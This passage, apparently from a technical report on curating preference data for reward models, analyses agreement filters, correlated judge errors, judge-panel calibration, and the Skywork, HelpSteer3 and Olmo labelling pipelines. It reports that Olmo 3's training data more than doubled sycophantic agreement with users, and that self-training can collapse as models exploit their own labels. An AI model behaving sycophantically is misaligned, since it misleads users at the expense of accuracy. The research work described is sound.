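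Flipping every disputed label replaces the original labels with the judge's, so the dataset is 80% correct whether the errors are independent or shared. The bound from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues implies that n labels with error rate ε are worth roughly n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The 100 original labels are therefore worth about 25 clean ones. With independent errors, flipping disputed labels raises this to 36, and dropping them raises it to 47. With shared errors, both methods give about 36, which is an overestimate because the formula assumes that the remaining errors are random.

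The errors left after filtering are probably not random. The filter catches human mistakes that the model doesn't share, such as misclicks and lapses of attention. It leaves the mistakes that both make, which are more likely to have something in common, such as a preference for long and confident wrong answers. Filtering can therefore remove the errors that training tolerates fairly well and leave the ones that reverse preferences.

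The overlap in the second column corresponds to an error correlation of 0.58, which is large but realistic for some pairs of labellers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. This average is between models, so it applies most directly when a model also made the original labels. The correlation between a judge and a human annotator could be much lower.

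People can detect the difference with a modest check. If they relabel 100 of the kept pairs, they should find about 8 errors in the first case and 18 in the second. Gold labels from the whole dataset also reveal the overlap indirectly. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of pairs on which both labellers are wrong, then

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b

With error rates of 25% and 20%, b is 5% if agreement is 65% and 15% if agreement is 85%. Both checks fail if the people doing them share the bias.

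Requiring several judges to agree doesn't remove the problem. Hossain and colleagues ran five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the 969 pairs on which at least three-quarters of the votes agreed. They then reversed 20% of the reference labels in two ways, to imitate different kinds of judge error. The majority was right on 90.1% of the kept pairs when the reversals followed simple style features such as length, but on only 79.1% when they fell on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already backed the response that the reversed label rejected. In the second case, the measured correlation among the judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so they looked more independent as their joint decisions got worse. The researchers chose those pairs so that almost every reversal produced a wrong majority. The experiment therefore shows that the filter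 can fail this way, but doesn't estimate how often it does in ordinary data.

Asking for another opinion on the same label has a similar weakness. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who approves a correct label with probability σ(w + b) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w + b), where w is the reviewer's skill and b is a bias that all the reviewers share. With w = 1 and no bias, reviewers approve correct labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27% of the time. With a bias of b = 2 towards the recorded label, they approve wrong labels 73% of the time. An approval rate of 73% therefore fits both a correct label judged without bias and a wrong label judged with it, and no number of further reviews can separate the two.

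A pipeline that treats reviewers as independent will weigh this evidence incorrectly. It multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7, for each approval and divides by the same amount for each rejection. Starting from even odds, seven approvals and three rejections of a wrong label bring the pipeline to 98% confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that this false confidence can grow without limit. Their alternative tracks correctness and bias together, and requests a new label or a final arbiter when another review would add little. In conditions where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this lowered the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately. The gain is small, and the method needs the strength of each bias as an input, so a developer would have to estimate it first.

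### What a confidence filter removes

Some filters use a score gap to measure how trustworthy a label is. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a method in which developers train eight reward models on the dataset and average their score gaps for each pair, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. They treat a fixed percentage of pairs with the lowest average gaps as mislabelled, and drop or flip them. This selects the pairs with the most negative gaps first, where the reward models score the rejected response clearly higher. If there are too few of these to fill the fixed percentage, the filter also selects pairs with gaps near zero.

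But a gap near zero can reflect honest disagreement, as with the summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11. Suppose a dataset has 800 clear pairs, on which 95% of people would choose the same response, and 200 close pairs, on which 55% would. With one label per pair, about 870 labels match the majority. Dropping the close pairs raises the share of matching labels from 87% to 95%, which looks like successful cleaning. Flipping the labels on the close pairs instead would correct about 90 of them and make about 110 wrong.

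Those 200 close pairs make up a fifth of the dataset but contain 57% of its statistical information about score gaps. The information from each label is P(1 − P), or about 0.25 for a close pair and 0.05 for a clear one. This calculation assumes that annotators' disagreement reflects real preferences. If they were guessing because they couldn't follow a proof, the labels would train the reward model to score the two answers equally when one is better. Score gaps don't show which case applies, though a person with the right expertise might be able to tell.

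The arithmetic that makes the agreement filter work also removes most minority preferences. If two labellers make independent errors, the odds that a kept label is right are the product of their individual odds, so 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 combine to give 12 to 1, or 92%. Now suppose that 70% of people like blunt answers and 30% like gentle ones, and that a judge picks the blunt answer 90% of the time. The odds that a kept label favours bluntness are 7 to 3 times 9 to 1, or 21 to 1, which is about 95%. A reward model trained on the filtered data learns a score gap of 3.0, although a gap of 0.85 would match these people's preferences. The filter turns a moderate majority into near-unanimity even though no one made a mistake.

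Scoring models trained on the dataset they will clean can also learn its errors and cause correct labels to be removed. In the earlier example, only 38% of the labels comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one favoured the short answer. Reward models trained on those labels would learn to prefer the long answer and give the correct 38% negative gaps, so the filter would remove those labels first. Averaging eight models would not prevent this, because they learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting points. *Clean First, Align Later* also describes a voting committee of publicly available reward models, which are not trained on the dataset being cleaned but may have learned the same bias elsewhere.

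### Labelling in repeated rounds

In self-training, a reward model labels new pairs, trains on some of those labels, and repeats the process. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) explains that training the model on every label it just produced would leave it unchanged. The usual solution is to keep only high-confidence labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) argues that this improves a reward model whose starting accuracy is above 50%, and the first round of self-labelling helped in all of its experiments.

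The noise formula suggests why a 50% threshold matters, and why average accuracy above the threshold may not be enough. For example, a reward model might be right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 40% of pairs with a long wrong answer, which are again one in ten. Its overall accuracy is then 85%. If its mistakes look random within each class, the next reward model can average them out. Accuracy then rises towards 100% on ordinary pairs, where most labels are right, and falls towards zero on the other pairs, where most are wrong. After a few rounds overall accuracy could reach 90%, and a developer watching only that figure would see steady improvement.

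A confidence threshold helps only if the model is unsure about the labels it gets wrong. Training a model on its own labels also makes it more confident in them, so a mistake that narrowly passed the threshold in the first round can pass easily in the second. *West-of-N* (2024) found that naive self-training, in which the model labels two sampled responses, made a reward model worse. Sampling many responses and pairing the highest-scored with the lowest-scored worked better. This reduces the chance of a wrong label, but it also selects the easiest pairs. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* found that close pairs had to be brought back in later rounds to avoid overfitting on simple ones, although the model's own labels are least reliable on close pairs.

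Another approach is to combine labels from several rounds. *ConsistRM* (2026) tracks the labels a model gives each pair over time, so that one noisy early label has less influence as the rounds accumulate. This can reduce errors that vary between rounds, but not errors that repeat in every round, such as a consistent preference for the longer answer.

In related work on mathematical reasoning, a model samples many solutions to a problem and is trained to treat its most common answer as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels as the main cause of collapse. In preference training, each pair has only two possible labels and often no correct answer, so a similar failure might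 be harder to notice. New human labels in each round would expose it if they covered enough of the pairs that the model is likely to get wrong.

### Whether to keep the weak judges

A developer with many judges could keep only the most accurate ones or combine them all. The traditional argument for a large panel is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

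Shared errors undo much of this. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the ten small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, ρ was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. Their three frontier judges were each right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but together had an effective number of only 1.4. The formula describes how much averaging steadies the result and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the effective number with majority-vote accuracy, using nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and on one of the three datasets it scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8%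 for its best member.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping the weak judges when the goal is to estimate how likely a label is to be right. A curation pipeline often needs that estimate as well as the winning response. Calibration means using gold labels to adjust a panel's scores so that about 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are right.

A weak judge can improve these probabilities without changing the winner. Suppose that judge A is right 80% of the time, judge B is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that A's choice is right are 4 to 1 before B is consulted. If B agrees, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, which gives a probability of 86%. If B disagrees, they are divided by 1.5, which gives 73%. A's choice wins either way, so adding B does not improve accuracy. But a developer who can check some pairs by hand now knows to start with those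 on which B disagreed.

In Li's extension of the jury theorem, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A judge that is reliably right 30% of the time is therefore as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse its vote. Only a judge at exactly 50% adds nothing. This result requires the judges' errors to be independent. Li also assumes independence when stating that an extra judge can't make an ideally calibrated panel worse, but that result doesn't really depend on it. Anyone who knew exactly what every pattern of votes meant could ignore a useless vote, whether or not the errors were independent.

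Real panels have to learn those meanings from a limited number of labels. Li compared full panels with their most accurate members on four benchmarks, using between 38 and 174 judges, many of them reward models. Li used half of each benchmark for calibration and half for testing, and measured performance by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. Before calibration, the selected judges did better than the full panel. On JudgeBench, for example, the best five were right on 79.3% of pairs and the full panel on 73.9%. After calibration, the full panel's negative log-likelihood was lower than that of the best five on all four benchmarks, by 0.006 to 0.013 on RewardBench 2 and by 0.016 to 0.019 on JudgeBench. The only exception to the pattern was on LLMBar, where the best ten judges did slightly better than all 53, two of which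 were below chance.

The calibrated figures may be unreliable. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The calibrator uses only the panel's combined score, so it normally can't distinguish pairs the panel judged correctly from pairs with the same score that the panel got wrong. It could reach 100% if the data recorded the right response in the same way for every pair, because it could then learn to give that answer every time. Li randomised the order in which the added judges saw the responses, but this doesn't establish how the data recorded their verdicts. Li also notes that calibration barely changed the ranking of the scores, but moving every score to the same side of 50% would preserve the ranking too. Until someone repeats the comparison with the right answer's position randomised in the data, the theoretical argument is more convincing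 than the benchmark results.

The number of gold labels also limits how much a developer can learn from a large panel. Seven judges that each choose A or B can produce 128 patterns of votes, and a few hundred labels leave many patterns with little or no data. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) tested this with seven judges, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, on four benchmarks at several label budgets. Simple methods that estimate roughly one weight per judge had lower error than a full table of patterns in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The full table won on artificial data in which the answer depended on a combination of six judges, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. An extra judge is therefore worth keeping only if there are enough human labels to learn what its votes mean.

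All of this assumes that a right answer exists to calibrate against. Li also studied six datasets of subjective preferences, including MT-Bench, UltraFeedback and two from Arena, to test whether outside signs of reliability could show which comparisons deserve more weight. These signs included a rater's English proficiency, possible fatigue and the number of reviews. On four datasets, the best sign changed the negative log-likelihood by 0.0002 or less, which was equivalent to no effect in the tests. On the original Arena data and UltraFeedback, the weighting made predictions worse. The text describes all six results as equivalent to zero, but the results table gives no equivalence test for these two. None of the tests compared a full panel with a selected one, so they don't show whether keeping weak judges helps with matters of taste. They do count against the shortcut of using background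 information to guess whose preferences to trust.

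## Pipelines whose builders have described them

SynPref-40M is a collection of 40 million preference pairs, made with a pipeline that combines agreement filters, panels of judges and repeated rounds of labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built it at the company Skywork AI and used it to train eight reward models. Their paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reports that the best of these beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. It describes the labelling in enough detail to show which decisions people made and which they left to models.

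### The starting pool and the five attributes

Liu and colleagues collected the pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. They first tried sampling new responses, but this cost too much at such a scale. Over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or response that a language model wrote, more than 95% are in English, and nearly three-quarters involve requests for information or help with code. Every pair already had a label, so the team had to decide which labels to trust. Pairs that people had originally labelled went into stage 1, where people and models worked together on about a million pairs. The rest went into stage 2, which is fully automatic.

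In stage 1, before anyone checks a pair's label, language models write five attributes for the pair: the task category, how objective the choice is, how controversial it is, the qualities a user would want in a good answer, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. For the train question, the guideline might be to prefer the response with the correct arrival time. Eight models wrote the attributes, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. People who checked a random sample of 500 accepted 96.2% of the categories, 90.6% of the controversy levels and 87.4% of the objectivity labels, and gave the guidelines an average rating of 4.03 out of 5.

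The attributes set the standard that human annotators apply. Skywork's annotators judged each pair by its listed qualities and guideline, whereas annotators in most projects say which response they prefer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not fully capture minority preferences. If a model writes that the user wants a thorough answer when most users would want a short one, annotators who follow the guideline will make the same mistake on every such pair. They could catch the mistake, because they also checked and edited the attributes of the pairs they labelled, but they would have to question an instruction that looks reasonable.

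### How people made the gold labels

Stage 1 began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. Annotators saw the conversation, both responses and the attributes. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, and they could consult models such as o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and always made the final judgement themselves, so these are gold labels.

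To save time, a language model checked the objective pairs in batches before the annotators saw them, marking each response separately as correct or incorrect. In the train example, an annotator would see "correct" beside 16:15 and "incorrect" beside 16:05. Liu and colleagues write that the annotator "still reads the response in general", and that each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads 40 words in ten seconds. The fastest labels must therefore have involved very short responses or only a partial reading, and in the second case the annotator probably relied on the model's verdict. This saves a lot of work when the verdict is right, but annotators may also rely on it when it is wrong.

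The annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. This probably made the gold labels more accurate, but it also made them less representative. The models classified about a quarter of the pairs as subjective. Models later judged those pairs using examples from a gold set that favours objective ones.

GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took part in every step of the labelling. All four wrote attributes, were available to advise annotators, and later voted on silver labels. If one model's standard for a good medical answer is wrong, the same error can enter the guideline, the advice to annotators and the votes. The resulting agreement between annotators and the model would look like independent confirmation.

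### Eight rounds of training and retrieval

Stage 1 ran for eight rounds. In each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver labels and kept the version that scored best on the gold labels. For every gold pair, they then used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate p, the probability the reward model assigns to the annotator-approved label.

The pipeline then searched the unverified pool for pairs that resembled its failures. It used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have similar lists, to compare each pair's conversation and attributes. The number of similar pairs it could retrieve, k, depended on p:

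k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean the result is rounded up. If p is 0.4, the reward model is wrong and the pipeline retrieves eight pairs. If p is 0.7, the reward model is right but with low confidence, and 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 rounds up to three. If p is 0.95, 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 rounds up to one, so the pipeline retrieves a similar pair even when the reward model is right with high confidence.

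Suppose the reward model gets 200 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and the other 800 right with 95% confidence. Retrieval would add up to 1,600 pairs similar to the failures and up to 800 similar to the successes. At those limits, two-thirds of the new pairs would resemble failures, although failures make up a fifth of the gold set.

Language-model judges labelled the retrieved pairs. For each one, the pipeline added up to eight similar gold pairs, with their human labels, to the prompt. Each judge answered several times, with the order of the responses randomised. The pipeline combined the answers first within each judge and then across judges. The early judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B, and the later ones included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, all with web search. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and judges from 2026 might need the human-labelled examples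 less.

This design makes heavy use of each gold label, including the wrong ones. Suppose an annotator mistakenly approves the response with 16:05. A reward model that correctly prefers 16:15 then appears to have failed, so the pipeline retrieves eight similar timetable questions. Because the mislabelled pair resembles those questions, it is also likely to appear in the judges' prompts as an example to follow. Good judges can work out the correct time and ignore the example, and the other examples may contradict it. Judges can't check tone or tact by calculation, so on those questions one annotator's mistake could influence several silver labels.

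The search also misses errors that the annotators and the reward model share. If both prefer a long wrong answer, p is high and the pipeline retrieves only one or two similar pairs. Even when the gold label is right, the search may not find the most relevant pairs, because it compares conversations and attributes, not responses. A reward model that favours length will fail on pairs about many subjects. The pipeline will retrieve more pairs about those subjects, but not necessarily more pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

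### Filtering the remaining 39 million pairs

Stage 2 checks the existing labels with two reward models: the best one from stage 1 and a gold reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. The main text describes a separate test for each model.

In the best-model test, the pipeline keeps a label if the best reward model gives it a probability above 0.5, which is a low bar. If the best reward model prefers the other response, LLM judges decide, with similar gold pairs in their prompts, as in stage 1.

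In the gold-model test, the pipeline keeps a label only if the gold reward model and either the best reward model or the LLM judges agree with it. About 5 million pairs passed without needing attributes or new labels.

The main text doesn't explain how the two tests fit together. The best-model test keeps some pairs outright that the gold-model test would reject. Appendix H.4 gives another version, without LLM judges, in which the pipeline keeps a pair if both reward models agree with its label and flips the label "where there is disagreement". The table compares the gold-model test with the appendix version, assuming that disagreement from either reward model flips a label.

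| Gold reward model | Best reward model | LLM judges | Gold-model test | Appendix H.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees | Not needed | Keep | Keep |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Agree | Keep | Flip |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagree | Discard | Flip |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Not needed | Discard | Flip |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | Either verdict | Discard | Flip |

The appendix may instead mean that the pipeline flips a pair only when both reward models reject its label, which would leave the three mixed cases without a rule. The best-model test would keep the pair in the fourth row, the gold-model test would discard it, and the appendix's rule would flip it. Another developer couldn't reproduce the filter from these descriptions. It is also unclear which version of the filter the appendix's human agreement tests measured.

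Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs. About 1 million came from stage 1 and 5 million passed the gold-model test, which leaves about 20 million. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these the best reward model approved and how many the LLM judges relabelled. The split matters because the judges had human examples to follow, while the reward model might have approved a label by a tiny margin.

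The two reward models also both depend on the gold labels, so they probably share errors, which weakens the filter. The gold reward model was trained on the gold labels directly. The best reward model was trained on silver labels that judges made with access to gold labels, and Liu and colleagues then chose the version that best matched the gold labels.

The other 14 million pairs went into a discard pool. For an experimental reward model, Liu and colleagues flipped the labels on pairs from this pool and added them to the 26 million. They describe the flipped labels as agreeing with humans, but in stage 2 that can only mean the labels agree with models that learned from human labels.

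### Where people stop looking

In stage 1, silver labels could enter training without human approval. People could influence the labels through the gold examples and see how well the resulting reward model matched the gold set. Liu and colleagues also checked each round against a separate set of human-labelled pairs, the closest thing in the pipeline to an audit set. They used the scores only for reference, and the pipeline would have continued whatever the result. The gold labels can't serve as an audit set because the pipeline uses them to choose reward models, prompt judges and train the gold reward model.

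No one labelled or reviewed pairs as part of stage 2, which supplied about 25 million of the 26 million pairs. A systematic error in the gold labels or the judges could therefore spread through 96% of the final dataset without any further human decision. The same goes for the flipped pairs. Liu and colleagues say that their budget didn't allow a rigorous check of that pool, that it may include noisy labels or unrepresentative judgements, and that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. They did check samples, but after the filter had run.

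People had the most control over the standard, through the protocol and the gold labels, and the least over how it was applied to unusual pairs. The pipeline is therefore best suited to correcting the kinds of mistake annotators had already seen. Stage 2 could miss a fault specific to Polish answers or legal advice if the gold set contained few such pairs.

### What the human labels cost

Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or less than 2%. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Some authors also labelled pairs without pay.

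The team's reported pace of about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week would give 78,000 to 117,000 over nine months. This is consistent with the stated ceiling of 500,000, but a reader who takes the ceiling as an estimate could overstate the human share by a factor of about five. A total near 100,000 also fits the paper's advice that roughly that many carefully selected gold pairs are enough to train strong reward models for the filter.

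The cost depends on which label count is right. At the stated prices, 78,000 to 117,000 labels would cost about $8,000 to $82,000, and 500,000 would cost $50,000 to $350,000. Neither range includes the cost of running the language models, which labelled hundreds of thousands of pairs several times each.

The paper includes a sample budget of $50,000 for other developers, with assumed prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver label and $0.01 for each pair in stage 2. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the rest on 500,000 silver labels and several million stage 2 pairs, but the silver labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000. Halving the silver labels to 250,000 would leave enough for 1.25 million stage 2 pairs, which still meets the paper's target of more than a million curated pairs.

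A team this small can follow a detailed protocol consistently, but each member's habits have a large effect on the labels. If there were 78,000 labels and 20 annotators, each person made about 3,900 on average. One annotator with a strong preference for formal answers could affect thousands of gold labels, and through them many more silver ones. In ablations, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in their reward models to the human labels, so the annotators' preferences matter even more.

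### HelpSteer3: many annotators and no language models

NVIDIA took nearly the opposite approach. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples that people labelled without help from language models. Scale AI and Translated supplied the more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions. Annotators could search the internet but were not allowed to use LLM tools. They needed a relevant degree to label science questions, experience as software engineers to label code, and fluency in any other languages they labelled.

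Three to five people judged each sample independently. They chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or said that neither response was valid, and gave a short reason. Wang and colleagues removed any sample that someone had called invalid and kept the three judgements closest to each other. They also dropped any sample whose three remaining judgements differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. The final label is the rounded average, and samples with an average of zero were released but not used to train reward models.

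The published kappa of 0.89 isn't comparable with the 0.40 among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs after removing outlying judgements and disputed samples. They also used a weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two judgements. Two people who choose different responses by a slight margin are two points apart and receive a penalty of 4, while two who strongly prefer different responses are six points apart and receive 36. Annotators can therefore disagree fairly often about which response is better and still have a high kappa. Wang and colleagues don't report in the main text how many samples they removed, so readers can't tell how much annotators disagreed to begin with.

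Using only human labels didn't prevent systematic error. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English-language samples, covering general, scientific and coding questions, and another on the multilingual samples. They tested both on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The English model chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

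The annotators could be the cause, since Scale AI supplied those for the English samples and Translated supplied the others. Scale AI's annotators also tended to give stronger preferences. But many of the prompts came from different sources too, and Wang and colleagues suggest that easier multilingual prompts might explain the milder preferences. They published the samples with their subject groups and suppliers, so other researchers can investigate such differences. Liu and colleagues give less information about their annotators and don't say how many gold labels the authors made themselves.

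HelpSteer3 involved at least 121,000 human judgements, since every sample kept at least three. That is slightly more than Skywork's team would have produced in nine months at its stated pace. NVIDIA used its judgements to confirm about 40,000 labels, with each annotator contributing about 19 of the retained judgements on average. Skywork used a similar amount of human work to produce perhaps 100,000 gold labels, which then guided decisions on about 40 million preference pairs. NVIDIA's approach better reduces individual annotators' random errors, while Skywork's covers far more subjects but depends on models to apply the human labels correctly.

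### Tülu and Olmo: pairs that no person labels

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the data and training methods for its Tülu and Olmo models, so readers can follow how its preference labels have changed. People don't decide the individual labels in the pipelines described here.

OLMo 2's developers followed the recipe from the earlier Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that they trained the model with DPO on preference pairs that included responses from its own development versions. Such data are called on-policy because the responses resemble what the model in training would write. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 used an UltraFeedback-style LLM judge to compare responses from a varied pool of models.

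No judge labelled the preference data for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took one response from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of another model's identity, but left the rejected ones unfiltered. People set the standard by choosing the two models, and the labels followed automatically.

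This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is very good. The paper reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs written and labelled by models no larger than 3 billion parameters performed almost as well as one trained with an existing recipe. The Olmo 3 developers saw a similar benefit. Training a 7-billion-parameter development version to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, but training it to prefer those responses over the rejected ones raised the score to 72.9. The gains were largest in mathematics and code, but one measure of instruction-following fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

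The benchmark scores of the two Qwen models give a rough idea of how often this rule mislabels a pair. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2% and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1%. If their errors were independent, only the larger model would be right on 54% of questions and only the smaller one on 6%, so the rule would order the answers correctly nine times as often as it reversed them. The reversed share is probably smaller, because the smaller model usually also gets wrong the questions that the larger one gets wrong.

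On the remaining 40% of questions, both models are right or both are wrong. On those pairs, the label teaches the model in training to prefer whatever else distinguishes the larger model's responses, which may include style and manners as well as better reasoning.

Later research found a fault of this general kind in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter version. The model's DPO data contained 125,000 pairs from the strong–weak rule, 125,000 from a process in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 open models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Its rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after the final stage of training.

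When the researchers trained separate versions on each of the two large sources, the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophancy than those from the strong–weak rule, which relies on a fixed assumption about which model is stronger. The paper calls the training data neutral, which suggests that a person reading individual pairs would have found little to object to. Researchers found the sycophancy problem by testing the model before and after training, and could then compare the sources because the data was open.

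The strong–weak rule may also be less effective for other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used five strong–weak combinations to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The average gain across seven benchmarks was 0.55 percentage points, and the best combination produced a gain of 1.32. The preference mix from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 produced a gain of 3.18. That mix draws on more models and, if it followed the recipe for the larger OLMo 2 models, used a judge, so the result doesn't show which of these led to the larger gain.

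### What is known about the leading laboratories

Outsiders know much less about the data behind the most capable commercial models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert ranks collecting human preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent collections of human preference data released for models. Outsiders have no figure for the latest models comparable to Skywork's 2% ceiling.

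Some indirect evidence suggests that people still do part of the work. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists to annotate data even though they had the strongest language models. The hiring shows that the companies valued the specialists' work, but not how many preference pairs the specialists labelled. Lambert notes that developers now also use people to write prompts and work on tasks at the limits of what models can do, so a company could spend more on human data while people label a smaller share of its pairs.

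Commercial contracts are one reason for the lack of detail. Lambert reports that the default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data. The price also discourages smaller teams. Lambert's example of a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. Data arrives weekly, and more of it is wasted in the early batches, while the buyer and supplier refine the instructions. Even the high estimate for Skywork's human labels is below $500,000. Many new teams instead use AI feedback or existing reward models, and so inherit human judgements collected by others, often without knowing who made them or under what instructions.

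## What changes when the human labels are taken away

People verified less than 2% of the pairs that Skywork kept. To find out how much that share contributed, Liu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system and compare the results. For each ablation, they trained a reward model on the altered data and averaged its scores on public benchmarks, which are sets of responses with a known ranking. A one-point gain means roughly one more correct ranking in a hundred.

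### One round of curation

The simplest ablation covers only the first of the eight rounds in stage 1. Every version used the same seed data, and all except the baseline added pairs from the same random sample of the unverified pool. One version added the pairs unfiltered. The others filtered them using LLM judges, people, or the full method, in which the judges had similar gold pairs in their prompts. The filters kept different numbers of pairs, so the amount of training data varied along with the labelling method. Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs each filter kept.

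Filtering by judges alone added 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues concede could be chance variation between training runs. Filtering by people produced a reward model 2.3 points better than the seed model. Once human labels were available, showing the judges similar ones added 0.9 points compared with giving them no examples.

The judges may have added so little because they were hardly better than the model they were meant to improve. The seed model averaged 71.0. Two of the early judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average 71.4 and 71.8 on the six benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used in their longer ablations. A panel should do somewhat better than its typical member, and this one also included the stronger o4-mini. Even so, the 0.1 gain was measured only with judges from 2024 and early 2025. Liu and colleagues say inference costs and API limits kept them from running automatic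 curation at scale with the latest reasoning models.

### People with and without tools

Skywork's protocol let the annotators in that experiment use search engines and language models. To see how much this help mattered, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of pairs under different conditions. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model improved from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw the attributes that models had written for each pair, it reached 72.1. With the full protocol and its tools, it reached 74.2.

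Of the total gain of 3.2 points, unaided human judgement accounts for 0.4, the model-written attributes for 0.7, and the protocol and tools for the remaining 2.1. Much of the gain credited to humans came from people using models. Not all of the 2.1 is due to the models, because under the protocol annotators also had a search engine and detailed written rules. The total equals the sum of the 2.3 and 0.9 from the one-round ablation, so the two experiments probably share their best result and don't confirm each other independently.

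Liu and colleagues used three separate sets so that annotators couldn't remember their earlier answers. They matched the sets by task, objectivity and controversy, and checked beforehand that reward models trained on each set scored within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4 points from unaided people are smaller than that difference, and the 0.7 points from the attributes are barely larger. Only the 2.1 points are clearly too many to come from differences between the sets. Practice could still have contributed if the annotators used the full protocol last, but Liu and colleagues don't report the order.

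Neither people nor judges made much measurable difference on their own, but people with tools made a large one. The ablation can't separate the effect of human judgement from that of access to information, because it has no condition in which judges had the same tools and no person made the final decision. Liu and colleagues don't mention web search for any of the early judges. On a question about the date of a treaty, an annotator with a search engine could beat a judge relying on memory, but a judge with a search engine might do just as well as the annotator.

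Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold pairs by several methods and measured agreement with the original human labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

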